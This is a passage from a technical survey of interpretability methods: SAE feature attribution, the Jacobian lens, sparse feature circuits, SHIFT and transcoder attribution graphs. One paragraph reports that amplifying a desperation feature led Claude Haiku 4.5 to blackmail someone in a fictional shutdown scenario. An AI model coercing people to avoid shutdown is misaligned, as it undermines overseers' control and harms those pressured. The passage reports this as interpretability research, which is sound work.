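However, the comparison does not isolate the value of the gradient. The attribution list came from paired completions of one model and the activation list came from two models, so the lists differ in their data as well as their formula. The comparison also did not include a list ranked by gradient alone. Dupre la Tour and Mossing expect a gradient-only list to be better for finding features to steer with, and attribution to be better for explaining a completion the model produced. They therefore recommend computing attribution on completions sampled from the model, not on text from elsewhere.

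### Why correlations cannot settle the matter

Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, prove that more data of the same kind is generally not enough for activation rankings to identify the features that cause a behaviour.

Suppose activations have two coordinates that are equal on every natural prompt. A researcher observes (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3), with outputs of 1, 2 and 3. The model might compute its output as x₁, x₂ or 5x₁ − 4x₂, since all three rules fit these observations exactly. But adding 1 to the first coordinate alone changes the output by 1 under the first rule, 0 under the second and 5 under the third. Other rules that fit equally well give negative effects. Correlations, significance tests and regressions on these observations cannot distinguish the rules, because they give the same results whichever rule the model uses.

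The problem arises whenever an intervention moves activations in a direction that natural prompts do not vary along. In the experiments of Guo and colleagues, more than 99.9 per cent of the length of a typical steering vector lay outside the range of variation in the prompts. Much of that is because they analysed groups of at most eleven prompts in spaces with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. The gradient avoids the problem because it comes from the model's own computation, which determines how the output would respond even in directions that the prompts do not vary along.

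Guo and colleagues then asked why a linear probe gives the wrong answer even when it fits well. The probe is a regression that predicts the output from a feature's activation across prompts, and its slope implies how much an intervention should change the output. The difference between this predicted change and the attribution is exactly the sum of three parts.

Curvature accounts for one of them, called the Stein residual. For example, if the output is 0 at an activation of 0 and 1 at an activation of 4, the regression slope is 0.25. But if the output follows an S-shaped curve that is flat at both points, a small change in activation at either point has no effect.

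Another part comes from whatever else varies with the feature. In the example with equal coordinates, if the model uses only x₂, a probe on x₁ still gives a slope of 1, but that slope reflects the effect of x₂. Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias. With SAEs, the omitted variable may be a related feature or the same feature at another token position.

The remaining part appears in ablation, where the change in a feature's activation depends on the prompt. Suppose the activation is 0 on one prompt and 4 on another, and the output's slope is 0 on the first and 0.5 on the second. Zeroing the feature changes the output by 0 and −2, or −1 on average. Multiplying the average change in activation, −2, by the average slope, 0.25, gives only −0.5. The other −0.5 arises because the feature is active on the prompt where the output is sensitive to it. Steering adds the same vector on every prompt,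 so this part is zero.

Guo and colleagues found this gap to be large in GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B on eleven tasks, mostly short factual, word and arithmetic questions. For features chosen by FDFI, a statistical measure of importance that accounts for dependence between variables, the median attribution was 3 to 5 per cent of what the probe implied. Curvature and omitted variables each contributed an error about as large as the probe's slope.

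### Predicting what an ablation will do

Gemma-2-9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. FDFI selected 39 features for this task. Zeroing the top-ranked one raised the probability to 0.353, while zeroing the one ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, even though that changed the activations only a quarter as much. On a standardised scale of log-probability, the gradient predicted changes of 0.012 and 0.224, close to the measured 0.015 and 0.201. Guo and colleagues chose this example after seeing their overall results, by a rule that required attribution to beat FDFI on the task, so it illustrates the difference but doesn't show how common it is.

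The evidence for that comes from thousands of single-feature ablations. When an ablation had any effect, the gradient correctly predicted the direction of the effect in 91 to 97 per cent of cases, depending on the model, compared with 17 to 35 per cent for the probe.

The probe scores worse than guessing mainly because the test counts a prediction of no change as a wrong direction. The probe uses only the last token position, so it predicts no change for any feature that is inactive there. Probes on activations averaged over all positions rarely had this problem, but they still gave the opposite direction from the attribution for 16 to 54 per cent of features. The gradient was less reliable for the size of an effect than for its direction. Its size estimates had a correlation with the measured effects of 0.94 in GPT-2 and 0.97 in Llama, but about 0.6 in both Gemma models.

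Steering experiments show where the estimates fail. Guo and colleagues checked how often each score's top-ranked feature was the one with the largest measured steering effect per unit of change, across 28 combinations of model and task. Choosing at random would find that feature in about three of the 28.

| Size of the steering step | FDFI | Probe slope | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation | 4 | 2 | 28 |
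| The feature's highest observed activation | 3 | 1 | 16 |
| 5 times that activation | 2 | 3 | 5 |

At the middle step size, steering changed the first token of the answer in only 5 to 22 per cent of cases. At the largest, it changed that token in 30 to 68 per cent, but for most features the effect differed from the attribution by more than half. Attribution is thus most accurate for steps that seldom change what the model writes. A researcher who plans to steer with large steps should use attribution to shortlist features and then test them.

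The effect of removing a set of features is even harder to predict. For the prompt "Italy's most widely spoken language is", removing the ten features chosen by attribution made "Italian" less likely, although the gradient had predicted an increase. Across all 28 combinations, sets chosen by attribution had larger average effects on new prompts than sets chosen by correlation, a rank test or probe slopes. They also had larger effects than sets chosen by FDFI in 23 of the 28, but this advantage was less certain because its interval included zero. Guo and colleagues designed this comparison after seeing their main results, and they chose the attribution sets to maximise an estimate of the effect they then measured.

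The study covers one layer in each model, and its main analysis includes only 23 feature-task pairs for Llama. It measures the probability of a known answer, which is narrower than a tendency to flatter or deceive. A high attribution doesn't show that a feature is necessary or sufficient for a behaviour, or that the feature is the only mechanism.

### Describing a feature by what it feeds into

A score measures how much a feature matters but not what it does. The output score of Arad and colleagues captures one aspect of what a feature does. It is high when amplifying the feature promotes the tokens its direction points towards. High output scores are concentrated in later layers. On AxBench, a benchmark for steering, keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.1 raised the result for Gemma-2-9B from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31. Arad and colleagues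 describe the gain as two- to threefold, but that is relative to the lower SAE results that AxBench had published. Prompting alone scored above 1.07.

The output score misses features that work through other features and do not promote a recognisable set of words. Goel and colleagues describe such features by the later features they connect to. Each connection has a virtual weight, which measures how strongly one feature's direction drives another feature's input. A large virtual weight may be irrelevant if the two features are never active together, so Goel and colleagues use TWERA, which weights each connection by how the features are active together on real text.

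They used TWERA to tell apart the two "green" features from the question about grass. One feeds into hexadecimal colour codes, and the other, which affected the answer, connects to features for naming colours in several languages, including one that promotes the word "green".

To see whether this works more generally, Goel and colleagues assembled ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature changed the answer to a given prompt when suppressed. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the candidates using different sets of information. A normalised rank of 0 means the right feature always came first, and random guessing gives 0.5.

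| Information about each feature | Normalised rank |
|---|---|
| Texts that activate it most | 0.457 |
| Texts and the tokens it directly promotes | 0.446 |
| Texts and its downstream features | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

The activating texts alone were barely better than guessing. Even with all the information, the right feature would rank between second and third on average in a group of five. The groups were hard by design, and ten is a small sample, so the result is modest evidence that downstream connections help.

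With so few candidates, suppressing each one would have been a more reliable way to find the answer. The descriptions are more useful for anticipating which prompts to test. In one case, several features seemed to be about desperation, but only one had connections that suggested acting on desperation and not just discussing it. When Goel and colleagues amplified that feature in Claude Haiku 4.5, the model blackmailed someone in a fictional shutdown scenario that it normally refuses to take part in. None of the other candidates had this effect.

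### The Jacobian lens

TWERA requires a trained set of features in later layers. The Jacobian lens uses only the model and its gradients to identify the words a direction promotes. It improves on the logit lens, which multiplies a direction by the model's final matrix without accounting for how the layers in between change it.

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), who introduced the method in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, estimate what those layers do on average. A Jacobian is a table of slopes, here the slope of every number in the final residual stream with respect to every number in the stream at layer ℓ. They average it over 1,000 prompts, over token positions and over all later positions that a change could affect. If J is the average, W the final matrix and v a feature's direction, the scores for all tokens are

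W J v

Suppose W assigns "red" the direction (1, 0) and "green" the direction (0, 1), and the feature's direction is (1, 0). The logit lens gives "red" a score of 1 and "green" a score of 0. If the later layers on average turn (1, 0) into (0.2, 0.9), the Jacobian lens gives "red" a score of 0.2 and "green" a score of 0.9, so the feature's top token is now "green". *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) interprets single directions this way, by listing the tokens with the highest and lowest scores.

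These scores are gradients that don't include the activation, so they describe what the direction tends to promote whether or not it is active. They are also averages, so a feature that promotes a word in half of all contexts and suppresses it in the other half can score zero, although it matters in both. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) relates the averaged Jacobian to the best possible linear readout and attributes the differences between them to nonlinear layers and non-Gaussian activations. Like these differences, the Stein residual is zero when the model is linear or its activations are Gaussian.

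The original lens reads only words that are single tokens, and its output is mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. The noise may come from errors that build up on the way back through the network, so *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* builds a new lens using the fixed-nonlinearity rules of RelP. On the prompt "The capital of the country where sushi originated is", the new lens shows "Japan" at layer 2, while the original shows it only at layer 14. Removing the new lens's directions also harmed the answers more than removing the original's on nearly all the models tested, though the new lens's readouts were no better on the smallest models.

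In October 2026, Ayonrinde and Lindsey refined the method again with the J++ lens, described in *Circuits Updates*. Some token positions have very noisy gradients that spoil the average. The J++ lens groups the activations at each layer into clusters, computes a Jacobian for each cluster and combines the Jacobians with learned weights, which mostly discard the bad clusters. It also uses the RelP rules and filters out spurious tokens. In Ayonrinde and Lindsey's tests, it revealed intermediate steps of the model's reasoning more reliably than either earlier lens. The lens is still one matrix per layer, so it cannot represent a feature whose effect depends on context.

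The lens may not help at all in small models. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* found the original lens worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. A good readout also does not guarantee a good intervention, and *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026) explicitly distinguishes the two. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, an invited review of the original work, expects the lens to be useful, within limits, for generating hypotheses about unusual behaviour.

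### What each kind of evidence establishes

| Evidence | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Activating texts | When the feature is active | Whether later layers use it |
| Downstream features and lens readouts | What the feature usually promotes | Whether it did so on this prompt |
| Attribution | Roughly how much its activation contributed to this output | What it represents, and what a large change would do |
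| Steering | What the model does when the feature changes by a chosen amount | Whether the feature caused the behaviour when nobody intervened |

The 53 and 40 per cent increases came from amplifying the "provocative" feature in a model without the problem, so they show that the feature can produce the behaviour. To show that a misbehaving model depends on the feature, a researcher has to suppress it in that model and see whether the behaviour declines.

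## How are sparse autoencoder features joined into a circuit?

A ranked list of features at one site doesn't show which earlier features drive them or how they reach the output. Marks and colleagues therefore applied attribution to SAE features throughout a model and to the connections between them. They call the resulting graph a sparse feature circuit.

### Building the graph

The method requires an SAE for the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream of every layer. For Pythia-70M, a model with six layers, Marks and colleagues trained these 18 SAEs and one more for the token embeddings. For Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers, they used ready-made SAEs. The algorithm then has four steps:

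1. Rewrite every activation as its SAE features plus the offset and the reconstruction error. The error makes the sum exact, so the model's output doesn't change, but every feature and every error is now a node that can be patched.
2. Estimate each node's effect on the metric, by attribution patching or integrated gradients, and average over the examples.
3. Keep the nodes whose average effect exceeds a threshold in absolute value.
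4. Estimate the effect of each edge between the surviving nodes and keep those above a second threshold.

In step 1, computing gradients in the usual way would give every feature a gradient of zero. A program normally computes the error as the activation minus the SAE's reconstruction. If a feature's coefficient rises, the reconstruction rises and the error falls by the same amount, so their sum doesn't change. Marks and colleagues avoid this by treating the error as a constant when they compute a feature's gradient. For nodes in earlier layers, they pass the ordinary gradient through as if the SAE were not there.

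In step 2, plain attribution patching was accurate for most features and errors but underestimated effects in the first MLP and the early residual stream. Marks and colleagues therefore used integrated gradients with ten points. Because the nodes at one site don't depend on each other, they can all be moved together, so the number of backward passes grows with the depth of the model, not the number of features.

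An edge score has to leave out indirect routes. For an upstream node u and a downstream node d, it is

(∂m/∂d) × (∂d/∂u, with all nodes in between held fixed) × (u′ − u)

Suppose a plural-noun feature u falls from 2.0 to 0 on the counterfactual input. Its direct slope on a verb feature d is 0.5, and an indirect path through a third feature adds 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, for a total slope of 0.7. If the slope of m with respect to d is 0.8, the edge from u to d scores 0.8 × 0.5 × (−2.0) = −0.8. Using the total slope would give −1.12, which counts the indirect path as part of the direct edge.

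If the prompts share a template, the method averages a feature's effects over examples separately at each token position, so the same feature at two positions counts as two nodes. Otherwise, it sums the feature's effects over all positions before averaging, so each feature appears once. A feature with an effect of −0.9 at the subject and 0.3 at a later noun would be two nodes with a shared template, but a single node with an effect of −0.6 without one.

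Faithfulness and completeness are both measured by ablating nodes, so they test whether the circuit contains the right features but not whether the edges between them are right.

### Subject-verb agreement with features and with neurons

Marks and colleagues tested the method on singular and plural versions of four kinds of sentence.

| Structure | Example | Choice of verb |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | The parents | are / is |
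| Within a relative clause | The athlete that the managers | like / likes |
| Across a relative clause | The athlete that the managers like | does / do |
| Across a prepositional phrase | The secretaries near the cars | have / has |

For comparison, they ran the same procedure with neurons as nodes. Here a neuron is any single coordinate of an activation, including those of the residual stream. On held-out sentences, the feature circuits were far smaller:

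| Model | Features and errors needed for most of the behaviour | Neurons needed for half of it |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | about 100 | about 1,500 |
| Gemma-2-2B | about 500 | about 50,000 |

The difference in completeness was similar. Ablating a few nodes of the feature circuit eliminated the behaviour, which took hundreds of neurons in Pythia and thousands in Gemma. These scores ignore the first third of each circuit because early nodes mostly respond to particular words, and the held-out sentences use different words. Arora and colleagues also later found that MLP neurons give circuits as sparse as SAE features do, which weakens the neuron comparison.

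Human raters also found the features easier to understand than neurons. Marks and colleagues recruited raters from an online group of machine learning researchers and had them score neurons and features of Pythia-70M from 0 to 100 for interpretability. Random neurons averaged 33 and random features 53. The 30 features with the largest effects on subject-verb agreement across a relative clause averaged 62, while the corresponding neurons averaged 30.

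### Getting number past a relative clause

The verb after "The girls that the teacher sees" should be "have", to agree with "girls", although the nearest noun, "teacher", is singular. Marks and colleagues raised the threshold until the graph was small enough to label by hand, with 86 nodes for Pythia and 223 for Gemma.

Both circuits have two routes to the verb. In the first, features that detect plural nouns fire at "girls" and feed later features that promote plural verbs in general. The second starts the same way but also involves features that fire at the boundaries of relative clauses and prepositional phrases. Attention moves the subject's number to "sees", where the clause ends, and features there promote "have". Gemma also has features that track a noun phrase's number. They fire on every token of a phrase headed by a plural noun, except those in a singular phrase inside it, such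 as "the teacher".

The circuit for sentences like "The secretaries near the cars" shares more than 85 per cent of its features with this one in both models, which suggests a fairly general mechanism for handling the words between subject and verb. But this account is only partial, because the hand-labelled circuits have a faithfulness of just 0.21 and most of the behaviour depends on nodes below the threshold.

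### What the error nodes contribute

Node counts make feature circuits look smaller than they are relative to neuron circuits, because an error node is an entire vector and a neuron is a single number. In an earlier version of their paper, Marks and colleagues report that the errors account for 1 to 15 per cent of the variance in Pythia's activations. Removing the error nodes of the attention and MLP outputs did less damage than removing those of the residual stream. Some of the information needed for agreement therefore passes through activity that the SAEs don't capture. But error nodes can't produce the behaviour alone, since ablating a few features eliminated it even with all errors left in place.

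Caples, Nainani and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B*, object that error nodes make bad SAEs look better. A worse SAE leaves more of the activation in its error node, so a circuit needs fewer nodes to be faithful. At the extreme, an SAE whose features never fire would yield a nearly perfect circuit made entirely of error nodes. The objection seems right, so a circuit's size and faithfulness are hard to judge without knowing how much of the effect its error nodes carry. Marks and colleagues had noticed that better SAEs left a smaller share of the effect to the error nodes, and suggested using that share to measure an SAE's quality.

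### SHIFT: removing features that should not matter

Marks and colleagues also use their circuits in Spurious Human-interpretable Feature Trimming (SHIFT), a method in which a person reads a classifier's circuit and removes the features that should be irrelevant to its task.

The researchers trained linear classifiers on activations from Pythia and Gemma to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. In the training data, every professor was a man and every nurse a woman, so a classifier could score perfectly by detecting gender alone. The test data had equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. SHIFT didn't use the test data's labels, but for Gemma the researchers used them to choose the layer where the original classifier generalised worst, to leave the most room for improvement.

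The prompts had no counterfactuals, so the researchers scored features by the estimated effect of setting them to zero. The circuits contained 67 features in Pythia and 46 in Gemma. One example feature fires on words about women in biographies of women and promotes "husband" and "née". The researchers judged 55 of the Pythia features and 43 of the Gemma features irrelevant and set them to zero. In an optional last step, they retrained the linear classifier on the same biased data with those features still set to zero.

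The table gives test accuracy in per cent. "Gender" is how often the classifier's answer matches the person's gender, so 50 is ideal. "Worst group" is the accuracy at naming the profession in the lowest-scoring of the four groups.

| Method | Pythia: profession | Gender | Worst group | Gemma: profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 | 67.7 | 81.9 | 18.2 |
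| Random features removed | 61.8 | 87.5 | 24.4 | 67.3 | 82.3 | 18.0 |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 | 90.2 | 50.1 | 86.7 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 | 76.0 | 51.5 | 50.0 |
| SHIFT and retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 | 95.0 | 52.4 | 92.9 |
| Features chosen with test labels | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 | 80.8 | 53.7 | 56.7 |
| Neurons chosen with test labels | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 | 65.1 | 84.3 | 5.6 |
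| Classifier trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 | 95.0 | 50.6 | 93.1 |

With retraining, SHIFT nearly matches a classifier trained on balanced data. Retraining on biased data doesn't bring the bias back, presumably because most of the information about gender has been removed. In Gemma, removing the features did enough damage that SHIFT without retraining performs much worse than the concept bottleneck. That method gives the classifier only the similarity between a biography's representation and those of 20 words, such as "hospital" and "tenure", so someone has to list in advance what the classifier should use.

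A human reading descriptions chose features about as well as a procedure with access to the test labels. Marks and colleagues could not try this with neurons because they could interpret essentially none of them. They also had to leave alone some Gemma features that fire mainly on the marker at the start of the text, because nobody could say what these represent, although they can have large effects. Gender is an easy case for a human judge, since words like "husband" and "née" make the feature easy to identify. SHIFT would probably work less well against a bias that is harder to recognise from a list of texts.

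### Circuits for behaviours nobody chose

In the work described so far, a researcher picked each behaviour and wrote the prompts. Marks and colleagues automated this for Pythia-70M. They searched a large collection of text for tokens that the model had predicted correctly with high confidence (above 90 per cent in some experiments), and excluded those it could have predicted by copying an earlier pair of words. They represented each remaining prediction by a vector, such as its SAE activations or the gradient of its loss with respect to the model's weights, and grouped similar vectors into clusters. They then computed a circuit for each cluster, using the negative log-probability of the correct token as the metric.

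The procedure produced thousands of circuits. One cluster consists of numbered sequences, such as "Step 1", "Step 2", "Step 3". Its circuit combines two kinds of feature. The first kind promotes the next item in any sequence, and the second fires only when the word before a particular number appears again. When "Step" appears again after "Step 3", a feature of the second kind carries the "3" forward to the new "Step", and features of the first kind turn it into "4".

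Another cluster contains predictions of "to" before a verb. Its circuit has two mechanisms, though there had seemed to be only one. Some features fire on words that can come directly before "to", as in "They were excited to". Others fire on the object in phrases like "They asked us to".

These examples are informative, but Marks and colleagues call evaluating the clusters and circuits an open problem. The thousands of circuits come without labels, and nobody knows how many are as readable as the ones in the paper.

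A replication attempt on GPT-2 small suggests that many feature graphs may not explain the model's prediction. It applied the same kind of gradient scores to five single prompts. For each prompt, the test used the tokens promoted by the feature with the largest effect on the output. These tokens matched the model's top prediction for only two prompts: closing parentheses after "Copyright (C" and "question" after "To be or not to be, that is the". After "Good morning starshine, the Earth says", where GPT-2's top prediction was "hello", the feature seemed to be about computer code. Even in the two successful cases, the features further upstream either had no clear meaning or promoted casual exclamations.

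The result is evidence against the claim that tracing such a graph backwards explains a prediction step by step. The features it found may well have had the effects that the gradient attributed to them, since the attempt used only five prompts and didn't measure faithfulness. The researchers thought that SAEs trained separately at each layer could not provide a step-by-step explanation, and that a method would have to approximate the model across layers to do so.

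### In-context learning in Gemma

Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues applied the method to in-context learning in Gemma-1 2B, which has about 30 times as many parameters as Pythia-70M (*Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning*, 2025). In-context learning is a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. Given "hot → cold, big → small, fast →", the model should continue with "slow". The researchers used 23 such tasks, including translation, verb tenses and naming capitals.

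Earlier work had shown that the residual stream at the arrows carries a "task vector". Averaging it over many prompts for one task and adding the result to a prompt without examples makes the model perform the task. Passing this vector through an SAE gave a poor decomposition, with more than ten active features, most of them irrelevant. One reason is that the SAE was trained on individual activations and not on averages. Kharlapenko and colleagues instead treated the SAE's output as a first guess:

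1. Build a vector from the current feature coefficients and add it at the arrow of prompts without examples.
2. Measure the model's loss on the right answers, plus a penalty on the size of the coefficients.
3. Adjust the coefficients by gradient descent and repeat.

This took about 40 seconds per task and, across several models, removed 50 to 80 per cent of the active features without weakening the task vector's effect. The remaining features included some that the researchers call task-execution features. For example, an antonym feature activates in ordinary text on the "and" in "hot and cold", just before the antonym. In the prompts with examples, 90 per cent of the task-execution features' total activation was on the arrows. Adding one of these features usually improved only its own task, although the tasks of translating into English shared a feature.

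To find out what activates these features, Kharlapenko and colleagues turned to sparse feature circuits, which did not work without changes:

- **Positions:** they grouped tokens by role, such as input, arrow and output, and gave each feature one node per role. This is a compromise between keeping every position separate and merging them all.
- **Metric:** they scored the answers to all example pairs except the first. When they scored only the final answer, features for the task often appeared to harm the earlier pairs, possibly because circuits that copy from the prompt mattered more for the last answer.
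- **Ablation:** they set nodes to zero instead of to their mean.
- **Layers:** they searched only the last eight of the model's 18 layers. Before layer 6 the estimated effects correlated poorly with the measured ones, and for attention and transcoder features they became adequate only in the last third of the model.

Circuits of 500 nodes reached an average faithfulness of 0.6, but this is less impressive than it sounds because the researchers left everything in the first ten layers intact. Disrupting a task required ablating several hundred features, compared with tens for subject-verb agreement. The circuits were still specific to their tasks, since ablating one task's most important nodes until its faithfulness fell to 0.3 left other tasks mostly working, except closely related ones such as another translation task.

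The circuits contained a new group, the task-detection features, which fire when an example of the task has just been completed. Ninety-seven per cent of their activation fell on the output tokens. The two groups suggest a simple mechanism, in which a detection feature for antonyms fires at "cold" and attention carries this information to the next arrow. There it activates the execution feature, and the model produces another antonym.

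Kharlapenko and colleagues tested this connection by ablating the detection features' directions while holding the attention patterns fixed. The activation of the matching execution features fell substantially for most tasks, but the link was unusually weak for naming a person's profession and for turning verbs into their "-ing" form. This ablation test is better evidence than an edge score because it measures the effect on the downstream feature. However, it covers only the strongest pair of features for each task, and the researchers often saw several candidate features for the same role.

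### Pruning during the backward pass

Scoring every node and then applying a threshold can keep a feature in the circuit but remove all the later features through which it affects the output. Suppose feature A affects the output only through three later features, each with a score of 0.05, and the threshold is 0.1. A's score is 0.15, so it stays, but the three later features are removed.

Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024) proposed an early solution, hierarchical attribution, in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*. It prunes during the backward pass. As the gradient moves back from the output, it stops at any node whose score is below the threshold. The three small features drop out first, so A receives no gradient and drops out too. The resulting graph is connected but omits A's combined effect of 0.15. The method can easily lose an influence that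 is spread over many weak routes.

Ge and colleagues also made the gradients more exact. They replaced each MLP in GPT-2 small with a transcoder and held the attention weights fixed, so that each active feature affects the next linearly. In the resulting graph, the scores of the starting nodes (the token and position embeddings, once the errors are removed) add up to the output's activation. Researchers can therefore use the sum to measure how much of a logit the pruned graph accounts for, without running an ablation that could trigger self-repair. However, this measurement describes the linear replacement, not how the original model would behave with those parts removed.

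On 20 IOI prompts, hierarchical attribution recovered more of the logit than ordinary thresholding at the same number of nodes. The circuits involved the same attention heads that Wang and colleagues had found. The answer to "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to" is "Mary", even if the first two names swap places. Both versions use the same heads but completely different features. The model relies on a feature for a name after "and" when "Mary" is in that position, and on a feature for the likely main topic of the text when "Mary" comes first. This fits Kissane and colleagues' findings on the role of "and", although Ge and colleagues describe their own interpretation as non-rigorous and their analysis as specific to the prompts they chose.

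### Fewer SAEs and a learned mask

Marks and colleagues' method needs three SAEs per layer, or 240 for a model with 80 layers. Caples and colleagues used four in Gemma 9B, all on the residual stream and roughly ten layers apart. They left out error nodes and replaced the threshold with a mask, learned by gradient descent, that switches each feature on or off. The mask accounts for how features work together, which should avoid stranded features like A.

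On the four tasks tested, circuits found with learned masks were more faithful than circuits with the same number of features found with integrated gradients. One circuit reached 95 per cent faithfulness with fewer than 20 features. The difference in faithfulness was largest for predicting the output of short Python programs and small for subject-verb agreement. Indirect object identification (IOI) needed many features because a name needs its own feature in every SAE along the path to the output.

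One circuit exposed a mistake in the model. If a program looks up "Ethan" in a dictionary of ages, the model should predict a number when "Ethan" is a key and an error message when it isn't. The circuit relied heavily on features that fire on any repeated token. Caples and colleagues therefore wrote a dictionary in which "Ethan" appeared as a value but not a key. The model gave the digit "1" a probability of 66 per cent and the error message only 8 per cent.

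One reader of the post pointed out that in an earlier comparison, learned masks had done no better than ACDC, which tests edges one at a time. Caples and colleagues replied that the earlier comparison measured overlap with hand-made circuits, while theirs measured faithfulness and completeness. They added that SAE features might behave differently from heads and MLPs. When asked where the edges in their diagrams came from, they confirmed that the method finds only features. The edges show only the direction in which attention can move information.

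The most serious objection was that the circuits could miss computation that happens in the gaps between the SAEs. For example, a circuit built from a single SAE on the last layer could reproduce the model's behaviour almost perfectly and yet show almost nothing about how the model computed it. Caples and colleagues accepted that their circuits don't show how or when the model computes something, but argued that it is still useful to know which information has to pass through a few points and how it changes between them. They had not compared their four SAEs with a denser set, so how much of the computation the circuits miss is unknown.

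## What do transcoders and attribution graphs add?

Even with SAEs at every layer, an MLP separates one layer's features from the next. Because the MLP is nonlinear, the effect of one feature on another varies with the input. A transcoder replaces the MLP with features whose connections have fixed weights, and an attribution graph uses those weights to trace one answer back to the prompt.

### Why an MLP blurs the connection between features

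Suppose an MLP neuron computes ReLU(u + w − 2), where u and w are the activations of two SAE features before the MLP. An SAE feature after the MLP reads the neuron's output. Let u be 1.5. If w is 0, the neuron outputs 0, and removing u changes nothing. If w is 1, the neuron outputs 0.5, and removing u brings it to 0. So the strength of the connection from u to the later feature depends on w. A real MLP has thousands of such neurons, and the slope between two features combines their effects differently on each input.

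In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024), Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda give the example of a feature for Polish surnames. Patching may show that this feature activates some later feature on one input, but not whether a feature for English surnames would activate it on another. Averaging over many inputs gives a more general answer but doesn't show what happened on any particular input.

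A transcoder avoids this by predicting the MLP's output directly from its input. As in an SAE, each feature has an encoder vector e, which it reads with, and a decoder vector d, which it writes with. If feature i has activation aᵢ, it adds aᵢdᵢ to the residual stream. A feature j in a later layer reads the stream by taking its dot product with eⱼ, so i contributes

aᵢ (dᵢ · eⱼ)

to j's input directly through the stream. The dot product is the virtual weight that TWERA starts from, and it is the same on every input. Only aᵢ varies. With dᵢ = (0.6, 0.8) and eⱼ = (1, 0.5), the weight is 1.0, so an activation of 2 always contributes 2.

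The transcoder also has a nonlinearity, such as a ReLU, but it applies to each feature's total input, at a node that people can try to name. The MLP's nonlinearity is between the two features, in neurons that may be polysemantic. Ge and colleagues argue that if a feature's main contributor is active on a new input, we can largely expect the feature to be active too, unless new negative contributions have appeared. We can't expect the same of connections that run through the MLP itself.

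### Per-layer and cross-layer transcoders

A per-layer transcoder reproduces one MLP from that MLP's input. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) also reads from one layer, but each of its features has a separate decoder vector for that layer and every later one. The reconstruction of the MLP output at layer ℓ is therefore a sum over all layers up to ℓ:

ŷ(ℓ) = Σ W(ℓ′→ℓ) a(ℓ′), summed over ℓ′ ≤ ℓ

Here a(ℓ′) holds the activations of the features that read at layer ℓ′, and W(ℓ′→ℓ) holds their decoder vectors for layer ℓ.

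Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, trained cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) on an 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. They preferred CLTs to per-layer transcoders because models often write the same information in successive layers. In many models the residual stream grows across layers and the final normalisation then shrinks older contributions, so the model has to keep amplifying information that later layers use. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders produced a chain of seven steps, all Copenhagen features, which the CLT collapsed into features at layer 1.

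The shorter CLT graph is easier to read but may be less faithful to the model. In the per-layer graph, Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and they then reinforce each other. The CLT graph leaves out this interaction, which may well occur in the original model.

CLTs also have many more parameters than per-layer transcoders, since each feature needs about half as many decoder vectors as the model has layers. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that a CLT with 2 million features for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 would take about 210 hours to train on one H100 GPU, and one with 5 million features for the 9-billion-parameter version about 3,800 hours. They found that CLTs did at least as well as per-layer transcoders for the same training compute, because CLTs need fewer features in total.

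### Building an attribution graph

An attribution graph covers one prompt and usually one predicted token. Ameisen and colleagues build it as follows:

1. Run the model on the prompt and replace each MLP's output with the transcoder's reconstruction.
2. Add back the reconstruction error at every layer and token position, as a constant. The output now matches the original model's exactly.
3. Freeze the attention patterns and the numbers that normalisation divides by, at their values from the original run. The result is the local replacement model.
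4. Make a node for each token embedding, active feature, error and likely output token, and compute the edges between them.
5. Prune the nodes and edges that have little influence on the output.
6. Group features with similar roles and label the groups.
7. Test the resulting account by intervening in the original model.

After step 3, the only remaining nonlinearity is the one applied to each feature's total input. The edge from a source s to a target t is then

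A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

where w adds up every route from the source's decoder vectors to the target's encoder vector, through the residual stream and through the frozen attention heads. Suppose a feature at "Dallas" has an activation of 2.0, a head at the last position gives "Dallas" an attention weight of 0.5, and what the head copies has a dot product of 0.6 with the target's encoder, per unit of activation. Then w = 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 and the edge is 0.6. If the target's other incoming edges are 0.9 and −0.2, its total input is 1.3, leaving out constants.

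One backward pass from a target node gives all of its incoming edges when gradients are blocked at the frozen parts and at the earlier MLP outputs. The method therefore needs about one backward pass per active feature. To save time, researchers often start from the output and compute edges only for the nodes that seem most influential so far.

These edges have no approximation error, unlike the gradient estimates in the SAE circuits of Marks and colleagues, but they describe a model whose MLPs have been replaced with transcoders.

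### Pruning and grouping

A short prompt can produce millions of edges. To find the ones worth reading, the pruning algorithm takes the absolute value of every edge and rescales each node's incoming edges so that they sum to 1. If S is the resulting matrix of shares, the influence of every node on every other over paths of any length is

S + S² + S³ + … = (I − S)⁻¹ − I

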